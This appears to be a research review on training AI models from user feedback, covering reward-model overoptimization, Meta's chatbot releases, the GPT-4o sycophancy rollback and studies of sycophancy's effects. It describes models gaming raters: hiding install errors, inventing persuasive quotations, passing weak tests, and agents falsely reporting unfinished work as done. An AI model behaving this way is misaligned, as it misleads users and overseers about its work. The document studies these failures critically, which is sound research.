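| 15 | 0.4 ± 0.5 | 5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7 | 50.3 |

The count of seven is a little generous, since version 8 had a slightly negative result for breadth and no clear gain in depth. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 had gains on both measures that are unlikely to be due to chance. Image features, as well as better conversation, contributed to the gains. Version 9 introduced image generation, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, and version 10 began sending unrequested pictures, which the team calls the main driver of engagement in that release.

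Version 12, released in November 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to score well on a reward model built from public conversations. That model scored it above version 11 on 70.7% of prompts, the highest rate of any release. Under the reward model for internal conversations, its win rate against version 11 was only 43.7%. Real users of version 12 came back about as regularly as before, but they used it 2.9% less.

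Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. They made it a rule to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and began to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning.

This episode is weaker evidence against user signals than it first appears, because the reward model behind the 70.7% was trained on annotators' rankings of public conversations, not on thumbs or hearts. Version 12 shows that carefully controlled judgments can also fail under heavy optimisation. The predictors of continuing and of thumbs-up might not have caught the problem, since their scores trended upward from version 7 to version 12. Meta found the failure by measuring what people did with the new version.

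### Why a good score stops meaning a good reply

Version 12 is an example of overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human judges so that they could know the true score. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The true score rose at first but eventually fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

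They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler divergence $K$, which is 0 when two models give every reply the same probability and grows as they differ. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the true gain from choosing the best of $n$ replies closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad K = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how much the first steps help and $\beta$ how quickly the smaller reward model becomes misleading. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, choosing the best of 8 replies gains 0.80. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 replies and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. With these values, a few candidates give most of the benefit with little of the risk, which is a good argument for modest rejection sampling.

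Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to replies unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model would keep rewarding length even after it stopped helping. Random error alone would not cause the decline. If the reward model's score were the true score plus well-behaved independent noise, optimising it would still help, only less than the score suggested.

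Meta's ceiling guards against this. A high win rate means the new version has moved far in the direction the reward model scores highly, and probably beyond the kinds of replies used to train the reward model. Meta therefore takes a smaller step, releases the result, has annotators judge fresh conversations and retrains the reward model before going further. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same total distance into $k$ steps, with fresh judgments for each, raises the final true score by an amount proportional to $\log k$.

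Fresh data mattered a great deal at Meta. A reward model trained on judgments up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 61% of live-chat comparisons in its latest batch but only 50% in the next, no better than guessing. In another A/B test, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest version's conversations increased depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% compared with training on older prompts.

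More data allows larger steps, but the allowance grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from $M$ comparisons:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the spread in the quality of replies and $p$ is the fraction of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the model further cannot raise the limit on improvement and risks overoptimization. If $p$ is 1, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million increases the useful distance by about a fifth and the largest possible gain by about a tenth. These small increases reduce the main advantage of user feedback, which is its quantity. The predicted pattern closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward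 model. The formula also assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality apart from random error, which the four biases contradict.

The 65% ceiling has much less support than the general principle. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded it on public conversations, and they had the two largest gains in breadth of any release. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed under it, although version 14 had a win rate of 68.1%, and elsewhere they give the limit as 70%. Version 12 stands out more clearly in the gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points, compared with 11 for version 14 and less than 6 for all the others. But there has been only one failure, so neither warning sign has been tested much.

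### Engagement is a user signal too

The ceiling protects Meta from releasing a model that scores well but engages people less. It would not stop a model that engages people more but serves them worse, because the annotators chose replies for being engaging and the A/B tests measured engagement. Version 12 counted as a failure because engagement fell. If it had kept lonely people chatting longer while they saw less of their friends, it would have counted as a success.

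Gao and colleagues note that they measured only how far a reward model departs from the judgments it learned from, and that those judgments can also depart from what people really want. The hearts experiment illustrates this second problem. In the version trained hardest on hearts, the predictor's average score was 33% above the baseline and actual hearts were up by 28%, so the predictor was still fairly accurate about hearts. But that version was the least helpful of the three, and a developer who checked releases against hearts alone would have chosen it.

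In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) call this tension in companion chatbots the "engagement–wellbeing paradox". They argue that companies market these products as sources of meaningful connection but design some of them to deepen dependence, often at the expense of users' wellbeing. A seven-day test is also too short to show how such a relationship develops. In a four-week trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), relationship-seeking chatbots had an early lead in engagement, but it had shrunk by 62% by the twentieth session.

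A defender of the middle view can reply that the same method can be used with a different target. Meta could ask annotators which reply would do the user more good, and could judge releases by surveys and longer tests. Social media companies have already taken some steps like these, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Five of the seven platforms also used surveys about individual posts or videos. Because a platform can show a survey to a random sample of users, the answers depend less on the minority who press buttons.

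This is a good reply, but a better target may be hard to measure. One platform reported that its predictions of survey answers typically correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking rarely affect people's satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. A wellbeing question in a one-week chatbot test might therefore show no difference between versions even if one was gradually doing harm.

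Engagement is also a more reasonable target for entertainment than for tax advice. Meta did track other qualities. The share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Scores on one set of simple programming tasks fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14, though presumably few people use Instagram characters for coding.

Nie and colleagues name wellbeing as one purpose of these conversations, but they report no measure of wellbeing, loneliness, dependence or time spent with other people. They also report no trial comparing a version trained mainly on users' reactions with an otherwise identical version trained mainly on annotators' judgments. They don't compare rejection sampling with and without the two user signals either, so we can't tell from their results how much those signals contributed to the gains.

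## Can users tell whether the work was done well?

People who want to train models on user reactions assume that users usually notice when a model fails them, while critics expect models to exploit the failures users miss. Each side may be right about some tasks, and simple arithmetic shows how much depends on which failures users notice.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a booking system) succeeds at 30% of its tasks. Users thank it after 90% of the successes. They also thank it after 60% of the failures, out of politeness or because nothing looks wrong. Out of 100 tasks, 27 successes and 42 failures earn thanks. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a thanked attempt was a success is

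$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{thanks}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.69} \approx 39\%$$

The rule is easier to interpret as odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{thanks})}{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{thanks})} = \frac{0.9}{0.6} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.64$$

The first factor measures how well users tell success from failure, and the second measures how often the agent succeeds. If users thanked the agent after only 5% of its failures, 89% of the thanked attempts would be successes. If the agent succeeded at 90% of its tasks, the figure would be 93% even with the original, less observant users. Thanks are therefore least reliable on the tasks an agent does badly, where it has the most to learn.

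The agent could still improve at first by copying its thanked attempts, since 39% of them succeeded, compared with 30% of all attempts. But it would also copy failures that users can't see. Suppose that 40 of the 70 failures are hidden and 38 of those earn thanks, while users can see the other 30 and thank the agent for only 4. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to the thanks they earn, visible failures drop from 30% of attempts to 6% after one round, and hidden failures grow from 40% to 55%. Successes reach about 40% after two rounds and then decline, because hidden failures earn thanks slightly more often than successes do. After twenty rounds, users thank the agent for 94% of its attempts, but it succeeds at only 20% of them.

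### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what training does in general when raters see only part of what the model did or what came of it, a condition called partial observability. For example, people rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it read.

Let $G$ be the true value of what the model did, and let $G_{\text{obs}}$ be the value a rater would assign, given what she saw and what she believes about the rest. Her two possible errors are

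$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

The first is how much she overestimates the work and the second is how much she underestimates it. Lang and colleagues compare a trained model with the best possible one, and define two ways of going wrong:

- Deceptive inflation: the model makes raters overestimate its work more, on average, and its average $G_{\text{obs}}$ goes up.
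- Overjustification: the model makes raters underestimate its work less, on average, but the average true value $G$ goes down.

Lang and colleagues illustrate both with an agent that installs software while the user sees only a log. The values in this version are illustrative:

| What the agent does | True value | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and leaves errors visible | 2.5 | 2.5 |
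| Installs CUDA and hides any errors | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Installs NumPy with a short log | 10 | 3 |
| Installs NumPy with a long log | 8 | 8 |

CUDA is software that lets programs use a graphics chip. In this example, the installation works half the time, and a working copy is worth 10. A visible failure is worth −5 and a hidden one −6, since the user will take longer to find it. If the installation fails and the agent hides the errors, the log contains no mention of CUDA. When the rater sees such a log, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the installation failed, and otherwise assumes that the agent never tried, which is worth 0. She scores the log at $0.2 \times (-6) = -1.2$, so the average score for hiding errors is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-1.2) = 4.4$. Hiding errors scores better than showing them, which earns −5 for a failure, unless she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above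 83%.

The NumPy case works the other way round. NumPy is a mathematics package, and its installation always succeeds here, but the short log mentions only errors. A suspicious rater thinks that silence means success only 30% of the time, so she gives good work a score of 3. The agent earns a higher score by printing a long log, though she would rather not read it and it reduces the value she gets by 2 points. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was thorough, which leaves no time to plan the next week. A very trusting rater creates a different problem if the installation can fail, because an agent that skips it leaves the same silent log as one that succeeds, without risking an error message.

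Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always look the same to the rater. They prove that if training finds a model that is best by the rater's score but not by true value, and the truly best model isn't best by her score, then the trained model must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result also covers direct preference optimization, the method used in several of the experiments with users' complaints.

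Developers might be able to correct for raters' mistakes by working out what the raters believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a robot hand that raters, watching on video, sometimes credited with grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If developers knew that the raters believed the hand was grasping the ball, they could treat the praise as approval of grasping, and the hand would not learn to hover in front of the ball instead.

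Lang and colleagues tested the use of the rater's known beliefs in training, using four tiny simulations where ordinary training went wrong. This led to the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of those results to luck. In the CUDA case, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so no rating can reveal how much the user minds the suppression. Real users' beliefs also vary, and a developer would have to estimate them.

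### People checking answers against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could tell if a model's work was correct. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train InstructGPT. In one task, a model read a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), chose between two answers, and argued for its choice. A paid evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, models wrote programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check each one and could run their own tests.

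Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models. For the questions, they used two kinds of reward model, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study found that evaluators tended to write only two or three simple tests.

Training raised evaluators' approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the questions and 14.3 on the programs, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the questions with the first reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programs. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the increase.

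The trained models had learned to invent more convincing quotations and statistics, and to argue consistently for one answer where the untrained model sometimes switched sides halfway through. Their programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests more often. One incorrect program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

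This result became well known, but much of it may be due to faults in the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, around 87% of the questions were then impossible to answer from the text. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, so training can only make its answers more convincing.

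Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, a newer language model that could reason before it answered, and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the human evaluation, test the other reward model or retrain on the programming task, where the code had also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

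Their criticism is more credible because Carroll also worked on the experiments with simulated gameable users, and because they accept in the post that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They object to using this experiment as evidence about ordinary training with annotators. The experiment is still informative about the narrower case where the judge has no access to the facts. It also shows how hard checking can be, since evaluators who had the passage in front of them accepted over 40% of the wrong answers even before reinforcement learning.

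*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that shop, search and play roles. Some deceived their raters before any extra training, and reinforcement learning for task success raised the rate of deception to nearly 100%. A different evaluation method brought it close to zero. In the role-playing task, the resulting agent always admitted its mistakes, and the reward model gave it a low score for doing so.

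### Agents that report unfinished work

A user who delegates a task to an agent often sees only its final report, whereas a user who asks a question can at least read the whole answer. In the booking experiment, users could not see the error behind a false confirmation. That error was artificial, but several studies from 2026 show that agents often report success when they have failed.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of completion with the state of the system they were working in. Among agents that explicitly announced when they had finished, 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, came with a false claim of success. Models that reason at length were no less prone to this, and one of them reasoned its way to the conclusion that it had finished instead of checking.

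In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

An agent's report can also be mostly true and still mislead the user. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the change the user had asked it to update had not been updated. A user who saw 225 passing tests would have had little reason to check where the work had been uploaded.

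Some users later discover that the work was done badly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected users' accounts of failures and found that about 10% of the failures involved an agent misreporting what it had done. One person eventually discovered that the agent had not updated one of 15 files. If that person had given a thumbs-up on the day the agent reported its work, the rating would have stayed in the training data. The collection can include only failures that somebody noticed.

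### A model that learned from thanks

Kongsilp studied what happens when a model keeps learning from such reactions. A small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, worked through 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A simulated user reacted to each attempt, and every night the model trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study included 127 such runs, which Kongsilp calls lives, some of them on a second benchmark. They lasted from several days to a year.

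The experiments compared five judges. The scores below are averages on 50 test purchases after 14 days, on a scale of 0 to 100. A model that never learned scored 14.

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The user's clear praise, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its record of what it did and bought | 27 |
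| The model itself, with the user's words | The same record and the user's reaction | 23 |
| A separate model | The user's request, next move and words | 40 |

The last figure comes from a second experiment with the same simulated user, in which learning from the true outcome again produced a score of 62. Models that judged their own work improved quickly and then got worse. After a week, they averaged 55 if they did not hear from the user and 45 if they did. Both averages fell by more than 20 points over the next week. Five runs in which the model heard from the user continued for a full year and ended at an average of 5.

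The separate model, which Kongsilp calls a feedback sense, never changed during a life, so the learner could not alter how its work was scored. The feedback sense did fairly well when simulated users reacted plainly. Kongsilp then introduced more realistic users, who might settle for a poor purchase, complain politely or leave with a kind word. He built a second version of the feedback sense to interpret their reactions. One user asked for loafers, received nothing and ended by saying "thank you so much for trying to help me", and the feedback sense gave the attempt full marks.

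Three of the five lives with this judge collapsed after the first night, after each had learned from one to three polite give-ups. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, while the other two lives reached 55 and 57. Bayes' rule helps explain why the three scores stayed low. When a model stops succeeding, the second factor in the odds shrinks towards zero, so nearly all the thanks it receives are for failures. In these three lives, failures made up 96% to 100% of the lessons.

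A third version of the feedback sense ignored any reaction it did not first classify as a clear verdict on the result. It mistook only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%, but it also missed more real approval. Four of five lives scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, while the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. Using a larger model would not easily solve the problem, because the 32-billion-parameter model that labelled this version's training data mistook about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions for approval, although it had written them itself.

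The scores of the four successful lives then fell. By day 60 they were between 9 and 22, compared with about 62 for models that learned from the true outcome. At most 10% of the lives' lessons were failures, but they received only about two lessons a day, while the models that learned from the true outcome received about twenty. Having so few lessons is the obvious explanation, though lives in an earlier experiment had held their gains for two weeks with even fewer. A run that learned from only two true outcomes a day would help settle the question, but Kongsilp did not include one.

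Across 97 of the 14-day lives, the share of failures among the lessons correlated at −0.81 with the final score. The correlation was −0.61 without the lives that learned from the true outcome. Kongsilp points out that both figures are partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures for the judge to accept. The first night is a better test, since all the lives started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a feedback sense, seven learned from a failure that night. Six of those seven collapsed, and none of the other thirteen did.

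In all these shopping experiments, the user knew whether the purchase was right, so a system that interpreted the user's reactions perfectly could have avoided every bad lesson. Users lacked that knowledge in Kongsilp's last experiment, which used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash playing the customers. The agent changed bookings and orders in a database, but the customers saw only the conversation.

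Before any training, the third feedback sense accepted 34 of 292 conversations. Only 14 of those (41%) were successes, close to the 39% in the illustrative calculation. Feedback quality also depended on the business. For the online retailer, the feedback sense accepted 50% of successes and 6% of failures. For the airline, it accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so a thankful customer was a sign that the agent had failed. One likely reason is that the agent should refuse some airline requests, and customers are happier when it breaks the rules.

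Training on these reactions made the models perform worse. Over 30 days, 80% of the training examples were failed tasks for which customers had thanked the model. The customers were sincerely grateful, so the system had classified their reactions correctly. In three runs with a larger model, of 1.7 billion parameters, the share of test tasks solved fell from 23% to 4%. On the airline tasks it fell from 25% to 2%, whereas it rose from 28% to 35% for models trained on the true outcome.

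The comparison is less clear across all the tasks. The scores of the larger models that learned from true outcomes also fell, from 23% to 13%, probably because most of their successful lessons came from the airline and they lost skill elsewhere. With three lives in each group, the difference between 13% and 4% could be due to chance. The smaller model did slightly better with customers' reactions than with true outcomes.

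All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the shoppers' behaviour, so real people may be more or less polite. The third feedback sense was built after the second had failed, and its instructions included an example almost identical to the loafers customer's farewell, so its good results with those shoppers were not an independent test. The models were also tiny by current standards, and most of what they learned in the shop was to press the buy button. A large model trained on a broad mixture of data is unlikely to collapse after one bad lesson. The simplest finding probably does carry over, which is that even a model that reads a customer's reaction perfectly cannot get information from it that the customer never had.

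### Feeling faster

Even experts who can inspect all the work find some outcomes hard to judge. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 programmers run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one.

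Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, this means the programmers thought they had finished in 80 minutes when they had taken 119.

The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI, so they were not generally bad at judging time. They also rejected more than half of what the AI tools wrote. They could see the code and how long they spent on it, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI. If a programmer presses thumbs-up because she believes an assistant saved her an hour, her belief rests on a guess about that time.

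The slowdown result is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten programmers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

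The gap between what people felt and what was measured is the more lasting result, although it comes from only 16 people. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

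### Which outcomes users can see

A user can judge the outcome when the reply itself is what she wanted, or when she can check the result cheaply and actually does so. Her approval says much less when the work happens out of sight, when checking takes knowledge she lacks, or when success depends on a comparison with something that never happened. Many tasks have parts of both kinds:

| Task | What the user can see | What may stay hidden |
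|---|---|---|
| Telling a joke or changing the tone of a letter | Whether she likes it | Very little |
| Shortening a text | Its length and style | A missing qualification |
| Suggesting a line of code | Whether it matches what she meant to write | Bugs in rare situations |
| Building a software feature | Whether it runs when she tries it | Untested cases and skipped requirements |
| Reviewing a set of documents | The report | Files the agent never opened |
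| Changing a booking | The agent's confirmation | The record in the airline's database |
| Explaining a tax rule | Whether the explanation is clear | Whether it is correct |
| Saving her time | The finished work | How long it would have taken without AI |

The case for learning directly from users is strongest for the middle column, where users know better than any annotator what they wanted. For the last column, critics are right to keep user approval out of the reward. Hiring annotators doesn't solve that problem if they too see only the report or have three minutes to read a long passage. Annotators need access to the evidence and time to use it, or an automatic check has to replace their opinion.

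Even when users can see the outcome, they may not be able to tell whether the work was done well, because people can misjudge an outcome's later consequences. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from partial observability.

Product design also affects what users can see. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that false claims of success on τ²-bench were less common when an independent process could check the agent's actions, at 3% compared with 44% to 52%. An airline, for example, could send customers the updated booking straight from its database, so that they react to the new ticket rather than the agent's description of it.

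## Does approval now predict benefit later?

A user can understand a chatbot's whole answer and still have no way of knowing how well it will serve her, because its effects haven't happened yet. Someone who asks whether to confront her sister about money can rate the advice within seconds, but she may not talk to her sister until next week, and it could take years to find out whether that was a good idea.

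Her approval could still be a reasonable guide, since good advice tends to please people as well as help them. But advice can also please in other ways. Suppose that approval is the sum of a reply's quality $q$ and its flattery $f$, and that later benefit is $q - f$. If quality has a variance of 1 and flattery varies independently with a variance of 0.25, then

$$\text{corr}(q + f,\ q - f) = \frac{1 - 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.6$$

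A correlation of 0.6 between approval and benefit means that approval predicts benefit for the replies in the sample, but this may not hold for the new replies that training produces. If training raises approval by one point through better quality, benefit also rises by one point, but if it does so through flattery, benefit falls by one point. A developer can't tell from the original correlation which will happen.

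### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released its update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, fresher data, and changes to ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One was a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

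OpenAI's two accounts of the episode do not give the weights of these signals, but invented numbers can show how such a failure might happen. Suppose that a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs carry a share $w$ of the total weight, the combined scores are

$$\text{candid: } 0.8 - 0.3w \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.3w$$

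The two scores are equal when $w$ is one third. When $w$ is 30%, the candid reply leads 0.71 to 0.69, and at 40% the flattering one leads 0.72 to 0.68.

Training can turn these small differences into large changes in behaviour. If training penalises drift from the starting model with strength $\beta$, ideal reinforcement learning multiplies the odds between two replies by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their scores. If a flattering reply and its alternative are equally common at first and $\beta$ is 0.05, the model ends up choosing the flattering one 6% of the time when thumbs have a tenth of the weight, 40% at three tenths and 69% at four tenths.

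A developer can also make the candid reply lose without giving thumbs any more weight. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 0.60, thumbs have 0.25, and the remaining 0.15 goes to neutral signals, on which the two replies tie. The candid reply gains 0.12 from the primary signal and loses 0.10 on thumbs, so it wins. Suppose the developer then adds more neutral signals, each of which could look harmless when tested alone, and cuts the primary weight to 0.45 to make room. The candid reply now loses, because it gains only 0.09 from the primary signal and still loses 0.10 on thumbs.

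### How the developer was misled

OpenAI ran several kinds of tests before releasing the update. The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. None of the tests that a release had to pass measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

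Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were experienced designers who knew OpenAI's written specification of good behaviour, which discourages sycophancy, but they were mainly concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the users' reactions over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Users' approval therefore misled both learners. It probably pushed the model towards flattery, and then it reassured OpenAI that the new model was better.

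By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The monitoring included user feedback, so the wider public's reactions may have helped correct a mistake that a small test group's reactions had encouraged.

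This is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence of what caused the flattery. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and neither account includes a comparison with a version of the model trained without the thumbs signal. OpenAI has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead. OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

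### Coming back is not the same as benefiting

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) returned to that promise in August, reporting that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. The post gives no method or results. It does say that OpenAI looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

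A return visit comes later than a thumbs-up and is harder to give out of politeness, but people also return to things that do them no good. Other products also use return visits as a stand-in for benefit. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on Pinterest recommendations, defines its ideal long-term reward as whether a user returns and stays active, or takes any action, within a set time. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing chatbot releases by A/B tests also selects for retention, even if no reward signal includes it.

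This matters only if flattery brings people back. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, found that it probably does. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds.

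| Effect of the sycophantic replies | First imagined-dispute experiment | Second imagined-dispute experiment | Real disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The study counted apologising, taking the initiative to improve things, or changing one's own behaviour as repairing the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return for similar questions. They often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair. Thumbs ratings and return visits would both have favoured the sycophantic replies, even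 though these made people less willing to repair the relationship.

However, willingness to apologise is an imperfect measure of benefit. Forum readers had judged who was at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody established this for the real ones. Someone cheated by a friend may be right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions right after the exchange and did not follow up on the relationships.

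The comparison replies disapproved of what the user had done. The study didn't include a neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference could therefore come from criticism making people more conciliatory. In a later experiment with 1,099 people that did include a neutral chatbot, a single sycophantic conversation made people no more likely to blame the other person and no less able to take that person's perspective. These outcomes differ from willingness to repair, but the result suggests that criticism accounted for part of the effect in the earlier study.

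### What happens over weeks

That experiment comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which also includes one of the few trials that track both approval and later outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. The chatbot users had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters chosen because encouragement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

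People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than people with the other chatbots did, felt better afterward, and were more inclined to act on the advice. But over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. Ibrahim and colleagues trace part of this difference to how people compared the chatbot with other people. Those with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, while with the sycophantic chatbot the gap was only 0.13. Friends and relatives may have seemed less satisfying because the sycophantic chatbot made people feel almost as well understood.

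The harm was small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. How inclined people were to ask the AI for advice rather than friends and family was the only one of the four main outcomes specified in advance that clearly differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not differ in emotional well-being. The trial is therefore better evidence that higher ratings brought no later benefit than that they brought serious harm. It lasted only three weeks, so it cannot show whether the effects would grow or fade.

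In a separate experiment, 500 people compared all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A side-by-side choice records which chatbot people preferred, but not why.

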